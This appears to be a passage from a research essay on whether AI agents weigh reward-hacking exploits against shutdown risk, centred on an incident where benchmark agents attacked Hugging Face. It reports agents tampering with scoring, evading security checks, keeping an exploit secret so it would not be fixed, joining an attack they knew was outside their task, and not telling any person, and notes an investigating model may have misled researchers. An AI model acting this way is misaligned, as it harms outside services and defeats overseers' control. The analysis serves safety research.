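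An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. But many volunteers thought their score was already lost because their transcripts contained the string. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others wrote openly about helping their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of this behaviour.

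If agents do care about the group's success, the earlier comparison underestimates how much risk they will accept. If operators shut down one agent, the group loses only that agent's contribution, and what it learned may survive on the message board. The operators would have to stop the whole group for the threat of shutdown to deter these agents.

One agent came close to making the expected-value calculation that the argument assumes. It had prepared a way to tamper with the scoring when it submitted its answer. It put the chance that the string it had calculated would already be accepted above 90 per cent, thought that tampering could help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and put the risk of ruining its submission at perhaps more than 20 per cent. On those figures, tampering would raise its chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points and lower it by about 18 (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The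 agent removed the exploit minutes before submitting because it expected the exploit to lower its score, which is the same kind of reasoning as rejecting an exploit for fear of shutdown.

### What the agents expected people to do

The agents reasoned at length about how the scorer would respond, and often about how to get past automated security checks, but hardly ever about the people who might stop them. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid human detection, and these mostly concerned Hugging Face or other targets. The agents' attempts to avoid security checks were also short-sighted, usually aimed at whatever blocked the next step.

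In one exception, an agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, because someone might fix the weakness if many agents exploited it. This partly resembles the argument, since the agent was thinking about how to make an exploit last. Wijk and colleagues list it among the clearest examples they found but consider it relatively weak.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Only three to six agents considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the serious part of the attack began. Most of the others had stopped running by then, probably because of an external process unrelated to Hugging Face.

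The agents may have had little to lose, rather than lacking foresight. Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, and there is no evidence in the record that the agents expected any further score. In the earlier calculation for short episodes, an agent with only a few steps left takes the exploit even though it can predict the shutdown. The agents that thought their tasks were impossible had even less reason for restraint, because ordinary conduct was worth almost nothing to them. When w = 0, an attempt with any chance of success is worth making, however patient the agent is.

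The evidence that the agents did not have a particular thought is also weaker than the evidence that they had one. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote, though the investigators say that OpenAI withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

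### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave a system a real choice between a quick exploit that people would notice and a slower one that would last. Roth and colleagues threatened to replace models if they lost. The self-grading models could inflate their rewards forever without risk. The experiments with MONA, hidden incentives and a ceiling on reward also did not make an agent choose between a profitable hack that could get it shut down and a plan to prevent that shutdown.

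The benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident came closest to testing this, though by accident. The agents had a quick exploit, believed that the scorer would catch it, and worked on a slower one that they hoped it wouldn't catch. This shows that current systems can hold back from an exploit because they predict a response, even when the prediction is wrong. But the response they predicted was a failing mark, not a shutdown, and the slower exploit only had to work once, so nothing they did required them to value reward that would arrive after their score.

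A direct test would need a job with a known reward, an exploit that ends the run after a few steps, and another exploit that takes time to prepare but then removes the risk of being stopped. Researchers could vary how quickly the first exploit leads to shutdown. An agent that compares returns should keep to its job when the risk of shutdown is high and switch to the first exploit once the risk is low enough. A less patient agent should accept a higher risk. If a model's behaviour stayed the same across a wide range of risks, that would be evidence that it wasn't comparing returns.

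The reward in such a test would have to be the signal that trains the model. A prompt that promises points for winning, as in the games of Roth and colleagues, only describes a reward, and a model may follow it as it would any other instruction.
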